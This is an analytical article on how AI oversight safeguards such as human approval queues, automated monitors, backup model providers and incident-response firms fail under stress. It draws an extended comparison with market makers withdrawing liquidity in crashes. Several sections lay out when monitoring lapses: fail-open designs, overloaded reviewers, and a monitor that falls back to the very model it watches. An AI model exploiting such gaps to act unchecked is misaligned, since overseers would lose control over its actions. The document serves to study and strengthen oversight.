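# Safeguards that disappear under stress in AI oversight arrangements

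## Safeguards that work in calm conditions and fail under stress

A stress-contingent safeguard is one whose availability or quality changes when the system it protects is under stress. Many AI safeguards fit this description. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act through software tools, may need a person's approval before it changes anything important. A second program may screen its actions, another company's model may serve as a backup if the agent's own model goes down, and a security firm may be on call for serious incidents. All of these need spare capacity, which a crisis uses up. The same problem has a much longer record in financial markets, where the traders who make it easy to buy and sell on most days can pull back when prices fall fast.

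Microsoft's documentation for an agent that looks after cloud services describes an incident that goes well. At 3:47 AM, an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours and that no recent software release explains it. It also retrieves a record of a restart that fixed a similar fault. It then posts a proposal to restart the service, with Approve and Deny buttons. Someone presses Approve, memory use falls to 42%, and the incident closes.

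Now suppose that alert is one of four hundred. An attack has set off agents across the company, and each has a proposal waiting for approval. Most are harmless restarts, but a few would cut off customers or wipe the traces of the intrusion. Microsoft specifies that only the agent's designated administrators can approve, and two of them are awake. The company has a second AI model that screens proposals before they reach the queue, but requests to it are timing out. The engineers switch to a backup AI provider and get an "overloaded" error. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists this error among the responses its service can return when traffic is high across all users. The engineers also call the security firm they used last year, but it is not taking new cases.

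That night is hypothetical, though most of its failures have happened separately. What happens to the four hundred proposals depends on whether somebody, months earlier, chose to make the system fail open or fail closed. Failing open means letting an action proceed when the check on it cannot be completed, and failing closed means blocking it. If the system fails closed, the overloaded service runs out of memory. Failing open has a worse logical problem. Besanson (2026) points out in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for governing AI agents, that if actions go through whenever no reviewer is free, the review requirement does nothing under load.

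### Who does the checking

An oversight provider is any person, team, company or software service that checks AI actions or responds when they go wrong. This use of "oversight" is broader than that in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), which reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, and uses "oversight" mainly for later review and for governance. The distinction matters here because a provider can postpone a review of last month's logs until a crisis is over, but not an approval that must come before an action.

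Human reviewers are the most familiar kind of provider. On an ordinary day, a reviewer reads a proposed action, looks at the evidence and approves or refuses it. Microsoft makes this the default for its agent's responses to incidents and recommends it for production systems. The alternative is an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Often the automated system passes only some cases to a human reviewer, which is called escalation. In Besanson's worked example, a purchasing agent must escalate any order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if a manager doesn't answer within 600 seconds.

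An automated monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that compared human reviewers with this monitor in calm conditions. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. In real use, people approve 97% of prompts. The gap may be narrower elsewhere, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers knew that no codebase of theirs was at risk, but the human check was weak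 even without an emergency.

Monitors and reviewers usually work together, so problems with one create work for the other. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. If the small model stopped working and every action went to a person, the same people would face ten times their usual load without warning. Claude Code has a built-in handover of this kind, returning decisions to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

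A backup AI provider supplies models when the main provider is down. It may run the agent, the monitor or both. It normally handles a small share of requests at most, so customers learn little about how it would cope with all of them. The backup can also come from the same company. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code's usual monitoring model is unavailable, monitoring falls back to another model, which in most sessions is the one doing the work.

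The best-established emergency responders are incident-response firms, which investigate break-ins, shut the attackers out and help restore systems. Their work has always had busy and slack periods, and a firm can serve many clients with a modest staff as long as the clients' emergencies happen at different times.

### Three ways to lose a safeguard

Demand can exceed a safeguard's capacity. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 Sygnia, an Israeli incident-response firm, turned away so many hacking victims that its chief executive compared the day's refusals to the total from January to June. Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms, many of which put the rise in breaches that month at between 30% and 100%.

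A surge can overload reviewers even if the number of cases less than doubles. Utilisation is the rate at which cases arrive divided by the maximum rate at which reviewers or monitors can handle them. A team at 80% utilisation appears to have spare capacity, but 30% more cases would take it to 104%, and the backlog would grow for as long as the surge lasted. Delays become a problem even below 100%, because waiting times rise increasingly fast as utilisation approaches that level. Besanson compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be easily undone, and counts an escalation as ineffective if the wait is longer, even when the queue is stable.

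A provider can also have capacity left and choose to withdraw it. A market maker who stops trading in a falling market still has the computers and staff to continue, but staying has become too expensive. An outside firm that reviews AI actions might also stop if approving an action during an attack exposed it to a lawsuit. Clear cases of this seem rarer in AI oversight than cases of overload, but the power to withdraw exists. For example, Anthropic can temporarily turn off Claude Code's monitoring mode from its own servers, and sessions that would have used it start with manual approval instead.

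Overload and withdrawal can look alike to the customer, who is refused in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a higher payment at the time would have brought the provider back. It probably would not have brought back an overloaded team that had already worked through the night, but it might have brought back a trader who withdrew after weighing the fee against a likely loss.

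Finally, the crisis can disable the safeguard itself. In one incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, a settings change caused an internal service to repeatedly open connections to a component that other services shared. This disrupted the system that limits how many requests customers can make to Codex, the company's programming agent. When a part it relied on became unhealthy, the limiting system refused requests as though customers had used up their allowance. Customers with plenty of allowance left could not fix the problem, even by buying more.

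Real incidents often mix these kinds of failure. When ChatGPT became unavailable to some users on 20 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) traced the outage to a brief fault behind the system that authorises requests. The fault exposed a shortage of spare capacity there, and automatic retries then added to the overload. It is still worth distinguishing the kinds of failure because their remedies differ. More staff or servers help with overload, and a contract with penalties may help with withdrawal, but neither helps much when a monitor runs on the same broken infrastructure as the agent it is supposed to watch.

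Several safeguards can also fail at once because of a common shock, a single event that raises demand for many safeguards or disables many of them. If a flaw were discovered in software that thousands of organisations run, they could all want the same few responders in the same week, and some of their monitoring tools might need to come offline for repair. But simultaneous failure is weaker evidence of a common shock than it appears. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* compared the companies' published timelines and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble during the same 93 minutes, yet no company linked the incidents, and the stated causes differed. Whatever the cause, the overlap was a problem for customers whose backup plan was to switch from one of these services to another.

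### Why average availability misleads

Software suppliers usually describe a service's reliability as the percentage of time it works. That percentage is the right measure for a safeguard only if dangerous actions are no more likely when the safeguard is down than when it is working.

Let $q$ be the share of dangerous actions that arrive under stress. Let $a_s$ be the safeguard's availability under stress and $a_n$ its availability in normal hours. Then

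$$\text{share of dangerous actions unchecked} = q(1-a_s) + (1-q)(1-a_n).$$

The left-hand term counts the dangerous actions that go unchecked under stress, and the other term counts those that go unchecked in normal hours. The formula does not include the share of hours that are stressful, although that share drives the average.

If stress fills 1% of hours, a monitor that runs in all normal hours and half of the stressful ones is available 99.5% of the time (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5). That is about 44 hours of downtime a year, which many buyers would accept. But if half of all dangerous actions happen under stress, 25% of dangerous actions go unchecked (0.5 × 0.5). A buyer who took "99.5% available" to mean "misses one dangerous action in two hundred" would underestimate the unchecked share by a factor of fifty.

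The result depends mainly on $q$. Setting it to half is a strong assumption, because it implies that dangerous actions arrive about a hundred times as fast in stressful hours as in normal ones. That is plausible for an attack, where the danger and the overload have the same cause, but much less plausible for an agent's ordinary mistakes, which might rise and fall with the volume of work. The table varies $q$ and adds a second monitor that is down 1% of the time in all conditions.

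| Share of dangerous actions arriving under stress | Unchecked: 99.5% on average, but 50% under stress | Unchecked: 99% at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 1% |

The monitor with the better advertised figure is the better purchase only in the top row, where danger is spread evenly over the hours. In general, if $s$ is the share of hours under stress, the unchecked share exceeds average downtime by $(q-s)(a_n-a_s)$. The average is therefore accurate if danger does not concentrate in stressful hours or if the safeguard works equally well in normal and stressful hours, but it is badly wrong if neither holds.

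For equipment that acts only in an emergency, safety engineers' standard measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) equates with mean unavailability. Such calculations rest on assumptions about the demands. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assumes in its case study that demands come at most once a year, seldom enough to ignore their effect on the system's availability. Its calculation does allow for one cause disabling several redundant channels together. But an AI monitor in a crisis may receive thousands of demands in an hour, and the demands themselves can make it fail.

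Some evidence suggests that AI services go down particularly at busy times. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, the internet performance company Ookla counted 51 days of heavy disruption on AI platforms in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. The count is based on user complaints, so some of the rise may only reflect growth in the number of users. The timing of disruptions is stronger evidence. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes Claude's disruptions as clustered around demand surges, new model releases and periods of instability. None of this measures $a_s$ for a monitor, which a buyer would need to know, but it is evidence against assuming that $a_s$ and $a_n$ are equal.

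The formula also understates how many dangerous actions get through, because it assumes that every completed check succeeds. If the monitor in the example catches 89% of the dangerous actions it examines, as Anthropic's did in its test, the share that gets through rises from 25% to about 33%. The quality of checks can also fall under load. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, even though they were nominally still fully available. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that such saturation can develop unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

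### Why market makers are a useful comparison

A market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, earning the gap between the two prices. For example, one might offer to buy a share at $99.95 and sell it at $100.05. The ten-cent gap is the spread, and the number of shares on offer at or near those prices is the market's depth. Liquidity is the ease of trading a large amount quickly without moving the price much, so a liquid market has a narrow spread and plenty of depth. Someone who wants to sell 5,000 shares when offers to buy near the current price cover only 500 must accept lower and lower prices for the rest.

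On a quiet day, a market maker buys a share from one customer at 99.95 dollars, sells it to another a few minutes later at 100.05 dollars and keeps the ten cents. If the price drops to 97 dollars before the sale, the market maker has lost 2.95 dollars, the profit from about thirty uneventful trades. Every other seller is looking for a buyer at the same moment. IESE's *Market liquidity* (2026) explains, using the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as its example, that some of the traders who supply liquidity in electronic markets scale back when they struggle to interpret conditions.

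Market makers resemble some providers of AI oversight services in that they are private businesses that can leave, and their customers need them most when staying costs them most. Much the same is true of a company that sells access to a backup model or of an incident-response firm with more callers than staff. Markets have tried for decades to address this problem. A designated market maker accepts formal duties to an exchange in return for payment or privileges. The central duty, called a market-maker obligation, is to keep offering prices for a set share of the time, within a set gap between buying and selling prices, and for a set quantity. The nearest equivalent for AI oversight would be a standby contract, which pays a provider in advance to be available when called.

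The comparison is strongest for providers that choose to withdraw. It is weaker for the two administrators with four hundred proposals to read, because they have not withdrawn and no obligation could make them read faster.

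## Why market makers withdraw when prices fall fast

Market makers may pull back from a falling market because they already hold as much as they can carry, because their lenders want money back, or because they suspect that whoever is selling knows something they don't. Sometimes their software stops trading before anyone has made a decision. On bad days these reasons reinforce one another, and it is hard to tell afterwards which came first.

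### Limited capacity to hold risk

*Liquidity and Market Structure* (Grossman and Miller, 1988) models the cost of having market makers hold an asset between one customer's sale and another's purchase. In the model, some customers want to sell before buyers arrive, and news may move the price in the meantime. The sellers can wait and bear that risk themselves, or sell at once to market makers, who take on the risk in return for a discount.

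Let $C$ be the price concession, which is the gap between the price people expect later and the lower price at which market makers will buy now. Let $a$ be everyone's aversion to risk, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the price change during the wait, and $i$ the number of units the sellers want to be rid of. Each market maker buys until the discount no longer pays for the extra risk, which happens at $C/(a\sigma^2)$ units. The sellers face the same trade-off, so they keep that same quantity instead of selling everything. The model treats the sellers as one party, so with $M$ market makers there are $M+1$ parties sharing the imbalance:

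$$(M+1)\,\frac{C}{a\sigma^2}=i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C=\frac{a\,\sigma^2\, i}{M+1}.$$

Variance is the square of volatility, so doubling volatility multiplies the concession by four. A fall from ten market makers to two multiplies it by 11/3, or about 3.7. Together, the two changes multiply it by about 14.7. The table starts from a concession of five cents a share and keeps the size of the sell order the same.

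| Market makers | Volatility | Price concession |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal | 5 cents |
| 2 | Normal | 18 cents |
| 10 | Doubled | 20 cents |
| 2 | Doubled | 73 cents |

In the third row, no market maker has left, yet selling costs four times as much as usual. A rule requiring all ten market makers to stay in the market would prevent the situation in the last row but not the one in the third. It would also have no effect on $i$, and crashes usually bring larger sell orders than normal.

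In the model's long-run version, traders become market makers until the profits just cover the cost of being in the market. A more volatile market then attracts more market makers. The opposite seems to happen in a crash, because new firms need months to set up and a crash may last minutes. The capacity available in a crash is therefore whatever firms chose to pay for beforehand. Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang developed this point in a later model, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses to interpret the events of 2010. Being present all day is costly, so market makers choose to be able to hold less risk than a very large sell order would require. When such an order comes, they buy more only after a steep fall in price.

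In Grossman and Miller's account of the October 1987 crash, so many sell orders had built up by the morning of Monday the 19th that more than a third of the stocks in the Dow Jones index had yet to trade an hour after the opening. Prices in New York had to open about 10% below Friday's close. By eleven o'clock trading looked almost normal, but the market makers had spent the morning buying and had committed much of their capital. When another wave of selling came after midday, they did less to hold prices up. On Tuesday afternoon, orders that a week earlier would have moved the futures price by one or two ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price change) were moving it at least ten or twenty times as far.

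### Funding that tightens as prices fall

Market makers work largely with other people's money, and those people can also become nervous. In Chicago that Monday, many of the smaller market makers had left the trading floor by midday, some under pressure from the clearing firms that guaranteed their trades.

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, a 2009 paper by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, explains how margin requirements make a fall in prices worse. A lender requires a trader to cover part of each position, the margin, with the trader's own capital. Suppose a trader has $10 million and the margin is 10%, so the trader can hold $100 million of shares. If the shares lose 2%, the position is worth $98 million and the trader's capital shrinks to $8 million. That supports only $80 million of shares, so the trader has to sell $18 million of them into a falling market. The sales push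 the price down further and cause new losses, a cycle that Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a loss spiral.

In a margin spiral, the lender also raises the margin. At a 20% margin, the remaining $8 million supports only $40 million of shares, and the forced sale grows from $18 million to $58 million. The higher margin adds $40 million of selling, more than twice what the original loss caused.

Whether lenders behave this way depends on what they know. A lender who was sure the price had fallen only because somebody was in a hurry to sell would regard the shares as cheap, and might even accept a lower margin. But a lender who sees only the price can't tell a hurried sale from bad news, so the safe response is to ask for more margin. The model also explains why liquidity can vanish from many markets at once. The same firms trade in all of them with the same capital, so a loss in one market reduces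 what they can hold in the others. Lenders' demands for margin helped force hedge funds to sell US government bonds in March 2020.

### Fear of trading against someone better informed

A market maker with plenty of capital may still refuse to buy. Suppose a market maker offers $99.95 for a share worth $100. Most sellers need cash, and the market maker gains five cents on each share they sell. But a few sellers know of bad news that will cut the value to $98, and the market maker loses $1.95 on each share bought from them. If one seller in fifty is informed, the market maker still makes about a cent a share on average. If one in ten is informed, it loses an average of 15 cents a share and has to lower the offer to $99.80 to break even.

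When a market maker lowers its offer, sellers who merely need cash may decide to wait, while those with bad news still want to sell. This raises the proportion of informed sellers among those who remain, so the market maker has to lower its offer again. If enough sellers are informed, there may be no price worth offering, even if the market maker has not yet bought any shares.

Raman, Robe and Yadav (2016), in *Liquidity Provision Under Stress*, found evidence that this fear affects some traders more than others. They used account-level records of New York crude oil futures from 2006 to 2009, when electronic trading arrived and high-speed programs took over much of the business from floor traders. No one in that market had a duty to supply liquidity. The fast programs withdrew more than human traders did when volatility stayed high or when some traders were likely to know more than others.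 But the programs were less sensitive than people to plain liquidity shocks, such as a lasting imbalance between customers' buy and sell orders.

One episode in their data came close to a natural experiment. In the winter of 2009, storage tanks ran short at Cushing, Oklahoma, where the futures contract requires delivery of the oil. People in the oil trade could learn about the shortage in ways that programs relying on prices could not. Raman and colleagues also checked whether the anonymity of electronic trading explained the difference, and found that people behaved much the same on screen as face to face. More likely, the programs' only advantage was speed, which helps little against someone who knows more. These were early programs in a single market, though, and later ones may process news better.

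### Programs that pause and sellers nobody can see

Many trading firms program their systems to stop when prices move too far too fast, when losses reach a limit or when incoming data look wrong. Stopping makes sense for each firm because an extreme price may be an error, and if the exchange later cancels some of the day's trades, a firm that bought from one customer and sold to another could be left with only one of those trades. But firms watch similar signals, so they tend to stop together. Unlike the other mechanisms, a pause gives the firm time to check whether the price is wrong or the risk too great before anyone has reached a conclusion, and a person may have to restart the system.

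The firm most needs to know how much more selling is coming, and that is hard to see. IESE summarises a model by Giovanni Cespa and Xavier Vives in which this opacity is enough to make illiquidity reinforce itself. Some investors sell first because they have to. Others arrive later and could absorb part of the selling if they understood that it came from a temporary imbalance. If they can't tell, they trade more cautiously, and each new order then moves the price further. Everyone notices that prices have become more sensitive and becomes more cautious still, and the investors who most need to trade pay the most.

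Cespa and Vives favour a consolidated tape, a single public feed of data from all the places where an asset trades. They concede that it cannot prevent crashes by itself, since the United States has long had one and has still had severe disruptions. The tape records completed trades, but a buyer worried about the next ten minutes wants to know how much people still intend to sell. Grossman and Miller describe how some large investors in the 1980s tried "sunshine trading", announcing a large order in advance to attract buyers and to signal that no secret information lay behind it. People disagreed at the time about whether this broke the exchanges' rules against prearranged trades.

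### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Most of these mechanisms occurred together on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, which is unusually well documented. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Kirilenko and colleagues quote it at length and also analyze every trade in the E-mini market, where the fall began. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

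At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already volatile and liquidity was thinning, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

High-speed traders were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues defined them as the 16 most active of the accounts that bought and sold constantly while holding little, based on their behaviour on the three preceding days. Together, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups bought as the price fell and stopped at about their usual limits. Shortly before the lowest point, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought, and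 the price dropped further.

Fast traders did much of this selling to one another. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The regulators compared this rapid passing of contracts between firms to a game of hot potato.

The heavy trading also sped up the original seller. Over the 36 minutes of the crash and recovery, trading volume per minute ran at nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that aims for 9% of volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 do. The seller's program was designed on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more, but a good part of that trading came from firms getting rid of what they had just bought.

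By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Offers to buy had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's depth. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The worst prices came in individual shares and exchange-traded funds, after the E-mini had begun to recover. The regulators found that many firms' systems had paused when prices moved sharply. Some market makers came back with wider spreads or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market altogether. Sell orders kept arriving, many from small investors who had told their brokers to sell if a price fell below a set level. With the real offers gone, some of these orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which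 market makers had posted at absurd prices to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Shares changed hands for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Regulators later banned placeholder quotes.

People still disagree about the cause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected to the attention given to the sell order. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running, and that the seller was hedging a genuine $75 billion portfolio. These figures are a weaker defence than they look, because the program aimed for 9% and volume was high partly because fast traders were passing contracts to one another. The effect on the price depends on how many contracts somebody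 had to hold. While the E-mini was falling, longer-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. That is close to the 35,000 that the program sold in the same minutes, though other people might have sold more, or bought less, if it had not been running.

Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious over the years in their view of the fast traders. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile by how they responded. In a 2014 version, they argued more specifically that fast traders contributed by taking the last contracts at a given price before everyone else, which speeds up a price movement that has already begun. In the version published in 2017, they mainly report that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change significantly while prices were falling, whereas the slower market makers'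 pattern did.

That last finding offers little reassurance, because even on the calm days before the crash, the fast traders typically bought as prices rose and sold as they fell from one second to the next, whereas a traditional market maker buys when the price is falling. Their share of trading fell from about 34% on the earlier days to about 29% on 6 May, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts that day than they normally did. The amount they traded was therefore a very misleading measure of the market's resilience.

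### The price of liquidity when volatility rises

The Flash Crash lasted one afternoon, but Stefan Nagel's *Evaporating Liquidity* (2012) looks for the same pattern in more than a decade of ordinary share prices. Nagel reasons that a share that has fallen because somebody had to sell in a hurry should recover a little over the next few days as buyers arrive. The market maker earns that recovery for stepping in, and it is the $C$ in Grossman and Miller's formula. Nobody publishes market makers' income, so Nagel used share prices to calculate what a trader would have earned by buying shares that had recently done worse than the market and selling short those that had done better. He took this return as an estimate of the price of liquidity.

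He then compared it with the VIX, an index based on option prices that measures how volatile investors expect the American stock market to be over the next month. When the VIX was high, the strategy's expected return and its return relative to risk were both much higher. Both rose enormously in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Nagel attributed this mainly to traders who were short of capital supplying less liquidity, even though the rewards for supplying it had risen.

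The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it. In Grossman and Miller's formula, the concession rises with the square of volatility even if $M$ stays the same, and the reward per unit of risk, $C/\sigma$, doubles when volatility doubles, so both should rise somewhat even if no market maker leaves. Drechsler, Moreira and Alexi Savov offer another explanation in *Liquidity and Volatility*, based on the fear of informed traders. A market maker does not know how much private information is behind the orders, and loses money when volatility jumps. They find that the strategy's returns fall sharply at such moments, and that the usual price of insurance against volatility, taken from option markets, accounts for its average profit. On this view, market makers are charging a normal price for a large risk, and they need not be short of capital.

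### The cryptocurrency crash of October 2025

Funding played little visible part in the Flash Crash, which was over before most lenders could have reacted, but it was central to the crash in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. That day President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Within hours bitcoin had fallen more than 10%, and many smaller currencies had fallen far more. The data company CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of leveraged positions that exchanges forcibly closed within a day, the largest total it had recorded.

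Cryptocurrency exchanges check margins continuously and automatically sell a customer's position once the margin runs out, so a loss spiral that might take days among banks can take minutes. Falling collateral values added to the spiral. Some customers of Binance, the largest exchange, had pledged USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar. It fell to about 65 cents on Binance while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. Because Binance valued the token at its own market's price, these customers suddenly appeared to have too little margin, and the exchange sold their positions as well. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. It also said that the wider market had bottomed out before the worst of the token's fall, which would mean that the token made the crash worse for those customers but did not start it.

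Some exchanges also closed the positions of traders who were winning. When an exchange cannot sell a bankrupt customer's position in the market and its reserves do not cover the loss, it can close the profitable bets on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid, a large trading venue, used it that day. A market maker who owns a currency often also bets against it, so that a fall in price does no harm. If the exchange closes that bet, the market maker is left holding only the currency during a crash, and has good reason to sell it and stop buying. Traders' inability to see how much forced selling was going on also played a part. Binance published at most one forced closure per second, and CoinGlass warned that its own total was probably too low as a result.

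### Withdrawn or used up

Comparing a market maker's inventory with its limits helps show whether the firm withdrew or ran out of capacity. A firm that withdrew still has room to hold more inventory.

By that test, the E-mini market on 6 May 2010 mostly ran out of capacity. The fast traders and market makers bought until they reached their normal limits. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while longer-term sellers outsold longer-term buyers by about 34,000. Even if a rule had made both groups hold twice as much, some 22,000 contracts would still have needed other buyers. Most of the excess went to traders with no particular commitment to the E-mini. Many of them were probably selling shares at the same time to offset their purchases, which carried the pressure into the stock market. There, the regulators mainly describe withdrawal, in which firms paused or left while they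 could still have traded.

Being unable to buy and being unwilling to buy can each lead to the other. In Chicago in 1987, some market makers went home after they had taken losses and filled their inventories. Each firm sets its inventory limit according to what it expects to earn, and would presumably set a higher one if somebody paid for it in advance. But raising the fee at 2:45 p.m. would have done little to get a firm to buy if its inventory was already full and it was trying to sell.

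Besides penalties for leaving, clear rules on which trades the exchange will cancel can discourage withdrawal. When market makers' capacity is used up, the options are to arrange more of it beforehand or to reduce the selling it has to absorb. On 6 May the second would have been easy. According to the regulators, the same mutual fund group had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, taking account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May its program sold that many in about 20 minutes.

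## Market-maker obligations and whether they hold in a crash

An exchange can pay some of its market makers to promise to keep buying in a crash. Most large stock exchanges have similar contracts with designated market makers, but these tend to require much less than staying in the market through a crash. Most of the evidence that they work comes from ordinary days.

### The parts of an obligation

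In a 2012 Bank of England article, *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape*, Benos and Wetherilt list the duties that these contracts commonly combine. Besides the usual requirements on presence, spread and size, a contract may include a price-continuity duty, which forbids large jumps in the market maker's quotes. If a share is falling from £4.00 to £3.85 and prices move in steps of five pence, the market maker under this duty has to buy some shares at £3.95 and more at £3.90.

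Leaving out one duty can make the others nearly useless. A firm that must quote all day but has no limit on its spread can offer to buy at one penny. A firm that has a spread limit but no minimum size can offer to buy only one share.

In return, the exchange may waive the firm's trading fees, pay it a stipend, limit the number of competitors or let it see incoming orders early. Benos and Wetherilt compare the arrangement to insurance. Investors pay a premium in good times, through the market maker's privileges, and get some continuity of trading in bad times. The market maker expects to lose money when its duties bind, so the contract is worth signing only if income from calm days covers those losses.

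The table compares three contracts. Benos and Wetherilt describe London's main order book. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the Paris terms. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2018) gives the terms for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

| | London, 2012 | Paris, 2013 | New York, 2009–2013 |
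|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90% of each day | 95% of the session | All day, though at any price until late 2010 |
| Closeness to the market | Maximum spread, varying by share | At the best price 10% of the time | At the best price 10% or 15% of the time |
| Minimum size | Varies by share | €5,000 | None |
| Main reward | No trading fees | Lower fees, a small rebate, relief from French trading taxes | Rebate of 0.30 or 0.35 cents a share |

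Under the London exchange's contract, a market maker can't give up its role in a share within three months of taking it on, and if it leaves, it must wait three months to return. But when prices are volatile, the exchange may relax or suspend a market maker's duties at the firm's request.

The Paris exchange ended a firm's contract if the firm fell short of its obligations for long enough, initially two months. The firm then paid the standard fee of 0.55 basis points (0.0055%) on each trade and lost its discounts on data and on space near the exchange's computers. This could punish habitual absence but not withdrawal for a single bad afternoon. Bellia and colleagues also point out that the contract offered nothing extra for supplying liquidity when the market was in distress.

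### From specialists to stub quotes

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) once required more of its market makers. Until 2008, it assigned each share to a specialist, a firm that matched other people's orders and also traded with its own money. Specialists had a duty to limit price jumps between trades, and in return they could see the unexecuted orders in their shares, which helped them judge where the price might go. *Regulating Merchants of Liquidity* (Dolgopolov, 2016) quotes a stock exchange insider who argued in 1913 that some shares might have no market at all if specialists did not trade on their own account.

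Being a specialist was extremely profitable while most trading in a share passed through one exchange. In 2000, Goldman Sachs paid about $6.5 billion for one of the largest specialist firms. Electronic trading moved much of the business elsewhere, so specialists gained less from seeing the orders on their exchange and faced faster competitors with no market-making duties. In 2008, the NYSE replaced specialists with designated market makers, who had fewer privileges and fewer obligations. In 2014, Goldman sold its designated market-making unit, which covered more than 600 securities, for about $30 million. Goldman had bought a whole firm and sold only one unit, but the fall in price is too large for that to explain much of it.

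The NYSE dropped some of its market makers' duties, including price continuity and the maximum spread. The market makers still had to keep offers to buy and sell in the market, but for most of the day these could be at any price. Designated market makers who posted placeholder quotes during the Flash Crash, which traders call stub quotes, therefore still met the requirement on paper.

Later that year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) approved rules against stub quotes, due to take effect on 6 December. The rules required market makers to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best price available nationally. For shares in a trial of automatic trading pauses, the limit was 8% for most of the day. If the best offer to buy was $50, a market maker had to bid at least $46.

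But the band moves with the market, so once the best offer has fallen to $30, a bid of $27.60 is enough. The ban stopped market makers from posting quotes they never expected to trade on, and it would have prevented the one-cent trades of 6 May 2010. Unlike the old price-continuity duty, though, it does not oblige anyone to buy as prices fall.

### The European rules

The European Union instead made some market-making contracts compulsory. MiFID II, its 2014 directive on financial markets, requires firms that make markets by algorithm to sign an agreement with the exchange and to provide liquidity regularly and predictably. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) sets out the details and has applied since January 2018.

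A firm has to sign a market-making agreement if, on half of the trading days in a month, it trades on its own account and quotes competitive prices on both sides for at least half of the day's continuous trading hours. The agreement must commit it to quoting for at least half of those hours every day. Its buy and sell quotes can't differ in size by more than 50% and must stay within a maximum spread that the exchange sets. The firm therefore has to quote for little more time than it already did when it came under the rule, and a firm that quotes slightly less often doesn't have to sign.

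The duty to provide liquidity lapses only in a closed list of exceptional circumstances. These include war, strikes, civil unrest, cyber sabotage, and volatility extreme enough to trigger the exchange's safeguards for most of the instruments in a trading segment. Disorderly trading also counts if there is evidence of failing systems, multiple erroneous orders or insufficient capacity at the exchange. An individual firm is excused if it can't manage its risks prudently because of a technical fault, a ban on short selling, or problems with its regulatory capital, margin or access to clearing. A further exception applies to bonds and other non-equity instruments during certain regulatory suspensions. Scheduled announcements don't count as exceptional circumstances, even if they move prices sharply.

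These exceptions are understandable, but they closely match the reasons market makers leave. When a lender raises margins in a falling market, a firm that can no longer finance its positions may have both a financial reason and a legal excuse to stop quoting. A crash that affects more of the market is also more likely to trigger the volatility exception.

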